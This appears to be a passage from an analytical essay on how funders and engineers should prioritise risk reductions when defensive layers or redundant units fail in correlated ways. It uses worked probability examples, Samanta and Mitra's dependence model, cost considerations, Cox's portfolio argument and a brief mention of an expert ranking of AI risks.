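The advice to funders is to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times. A probability close to 1 is often a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so money should go to deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. If every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, a large budget should cover all three, because each layer becomes harder to improve once the cheap measures are in place.

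Because g and e are conditional probabilities, the formula holds even if the layers' failures are correlated. The advice needs something more: improving one layer must leave the other two probabilities unchanged. An invented example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose international cooperation has a 0.1 chance of breaking down. Each layer fails with probability 0.1 if cooperation holds and 0.8 if it breaks down, independently in either case. Then

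p = 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0521.

| Change | c | p | Fall in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.0521 | |
| Prevention fails half as often, but only while cooperation holds | 0.125 | 0.0517 | 1% |
| Prevention fails half as often, but only after a breakdown | 0.13 | 0.0265 | 49% |
| Cooperation breaks down half as often | 0.135 | 0.0266 | 49% |

Each of the three changes lowers c by between a fifth and just over a quarter. A funder who expected p to fall by the same proportion would greatly overrate the first change and underrate the other two. The first change prevents catastrophes that response and resilience would probably have contained anyway. The catastrophes that remain mostly occur without cooperation, so g and e rise, which cancels nearly all the gain.

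The same correlation makes resilience look ineffective. With no changes, e is 0.71, even though the layer fails only one time in ten while cooperation holds, because a risk that has already passed two layers has probably done so in a world without cooperation.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers. They discuss "risk factors" that weaken many defences at once, such as regional wars that hinder global cooperation, but leave open whether reducing such factors is better than working on particular risks. When the layers are strongly correlated, their question about halving is still useful, but a funder should also ask it about the risk factor and check whether each proposed improvement would work in the conditions that make the other layers fail.

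### Fewer mistakes or weaker dependence?

Samanta and Mitra reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for attacking shared causes. In their 1981 report on operators who repeat a mistake, they observe that it is often better to make individual failures rarer than to reduce the dependence between them. In their model, an operator makes a mistake on the first unit with probability p. If that happens, the chance of a mistake on the second rises from p to p + (1 − p)k, where k is a dependence factor between 0 and 1. The probability that both units fail is therefore

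kp + (1 − k)p².

Suppose p is 0.01 and k is 0.2. The next table compares this model with a pair of units where each unit fails from its own causes with probability 0.008, and a shared cause disables both with probability 0.002.

| What engineers halve | Repeated mistakes: both fail | Separate shared cause: both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00208 | 0.00206 |
| Individual failures | 0.00102 | 0.00202 |
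| Dependence factor or shared cause | 0.00109 | 0.00106 |

When a first mistake leads to a second, preventing the first prevents both. Clearer valve labels, for example, could halve the probability of both single and joint failures. When the shared cause is separate, such as a flood in the pump room, better pumps hardly help. Before choosing a remedy, engineers therefore need to know whether it would also prevent joint failures. An analyst who uses the beta-factor model with a fixed β assumes that it would.

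Samanta and Mitra also argue that engineers may be unable to reduce dependence enough. In their model with k = 0.2, if individual mistakes become ten times rarer, the probability that both units fail drops to about 0.0002. To get the same result without changing p, engineers would have to lower k to about 0.01, a twentieth of its original value.

Adding units is a third remedy. If failures are independent, two units with p = 0.001 are as safe as three with p = 0.01, because the probability that all units fail is 0.000001 in both cases. With k = 0.1, that probability is about 0.0001 for the pair and 0.0002 for the three, so using fewer, more reliable units is safer.

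Samanta and Mitra used 111 reports of errors in testing and calibration to estimate k at about 0.2 for two units, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for four. With p = 0.01, the probability that all units fail is then 0.0021, 0.0016 and 0.0021, so a fourth unit undoes the gain from the third. They concede that they adapted the same reports to all three sizes of system, so this is weak evidence against a fourth unit. If k stayed at 0.3, a fourth unit would lower the probability to about 0.001, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the hundredfold reduction that independence would give.

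### The price of each improvement

None of these rankings includes cost. For the three safeguards and their shared cause, halving the shared cause removes twice as much risk as halving one safeguard's failures, so it is better value only if it costs less than twice as much.

The best choice can also depend on the budget. Suppose the first halving costs $1 million for A, $2 million for B and $3 million for C, and each further halving of the same safeguard costs twice as much as the last. Halving the shared cause costs $8 million. With $1 million, engineers can only halve A, which lowers the risk from 0.0015 to 0.00125. With $8 million, they could halve A twice and B and C once each. If there were no shared cause, this would divide the risk by 16, compared with eight if they spent only on A. With the shared cause, the same four improvements lower the risk only to 0.00103. Halving the shared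 cause instead is slightly better, as it lowers the risk to 0.001.

A priority list can also mislead when the benefits of several projects depend on the same uncertain assumption. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems* that funders should choose a portfolio of projects instead of working down a list. Suppose projects X and Y would each prevent 100 accidents if a new monitoring method works, and Z would prevent 90 if a different method works. Each method independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the funder can afford two projects. Ranking by average benefit selects X and Y, which together prevent either 200 accidents or none. Choosing X and Z lowers the average from 100 to 95, but also lowers the chance of preventing nothing from 50 to 25 per cent. A funder who cares only about the average should still choose X and Y.

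*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, ranks risks by perceived danger and leaves out how feasible or effective countermeasures would be. It acknowledges that a moderate risk that is easy to fix might need a different approach from a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy, which might call for restricting deployment. The ranking can help a government decide which risks to investigate, but to decide where to spend, it would still need to know the cost and effect of each remedy.
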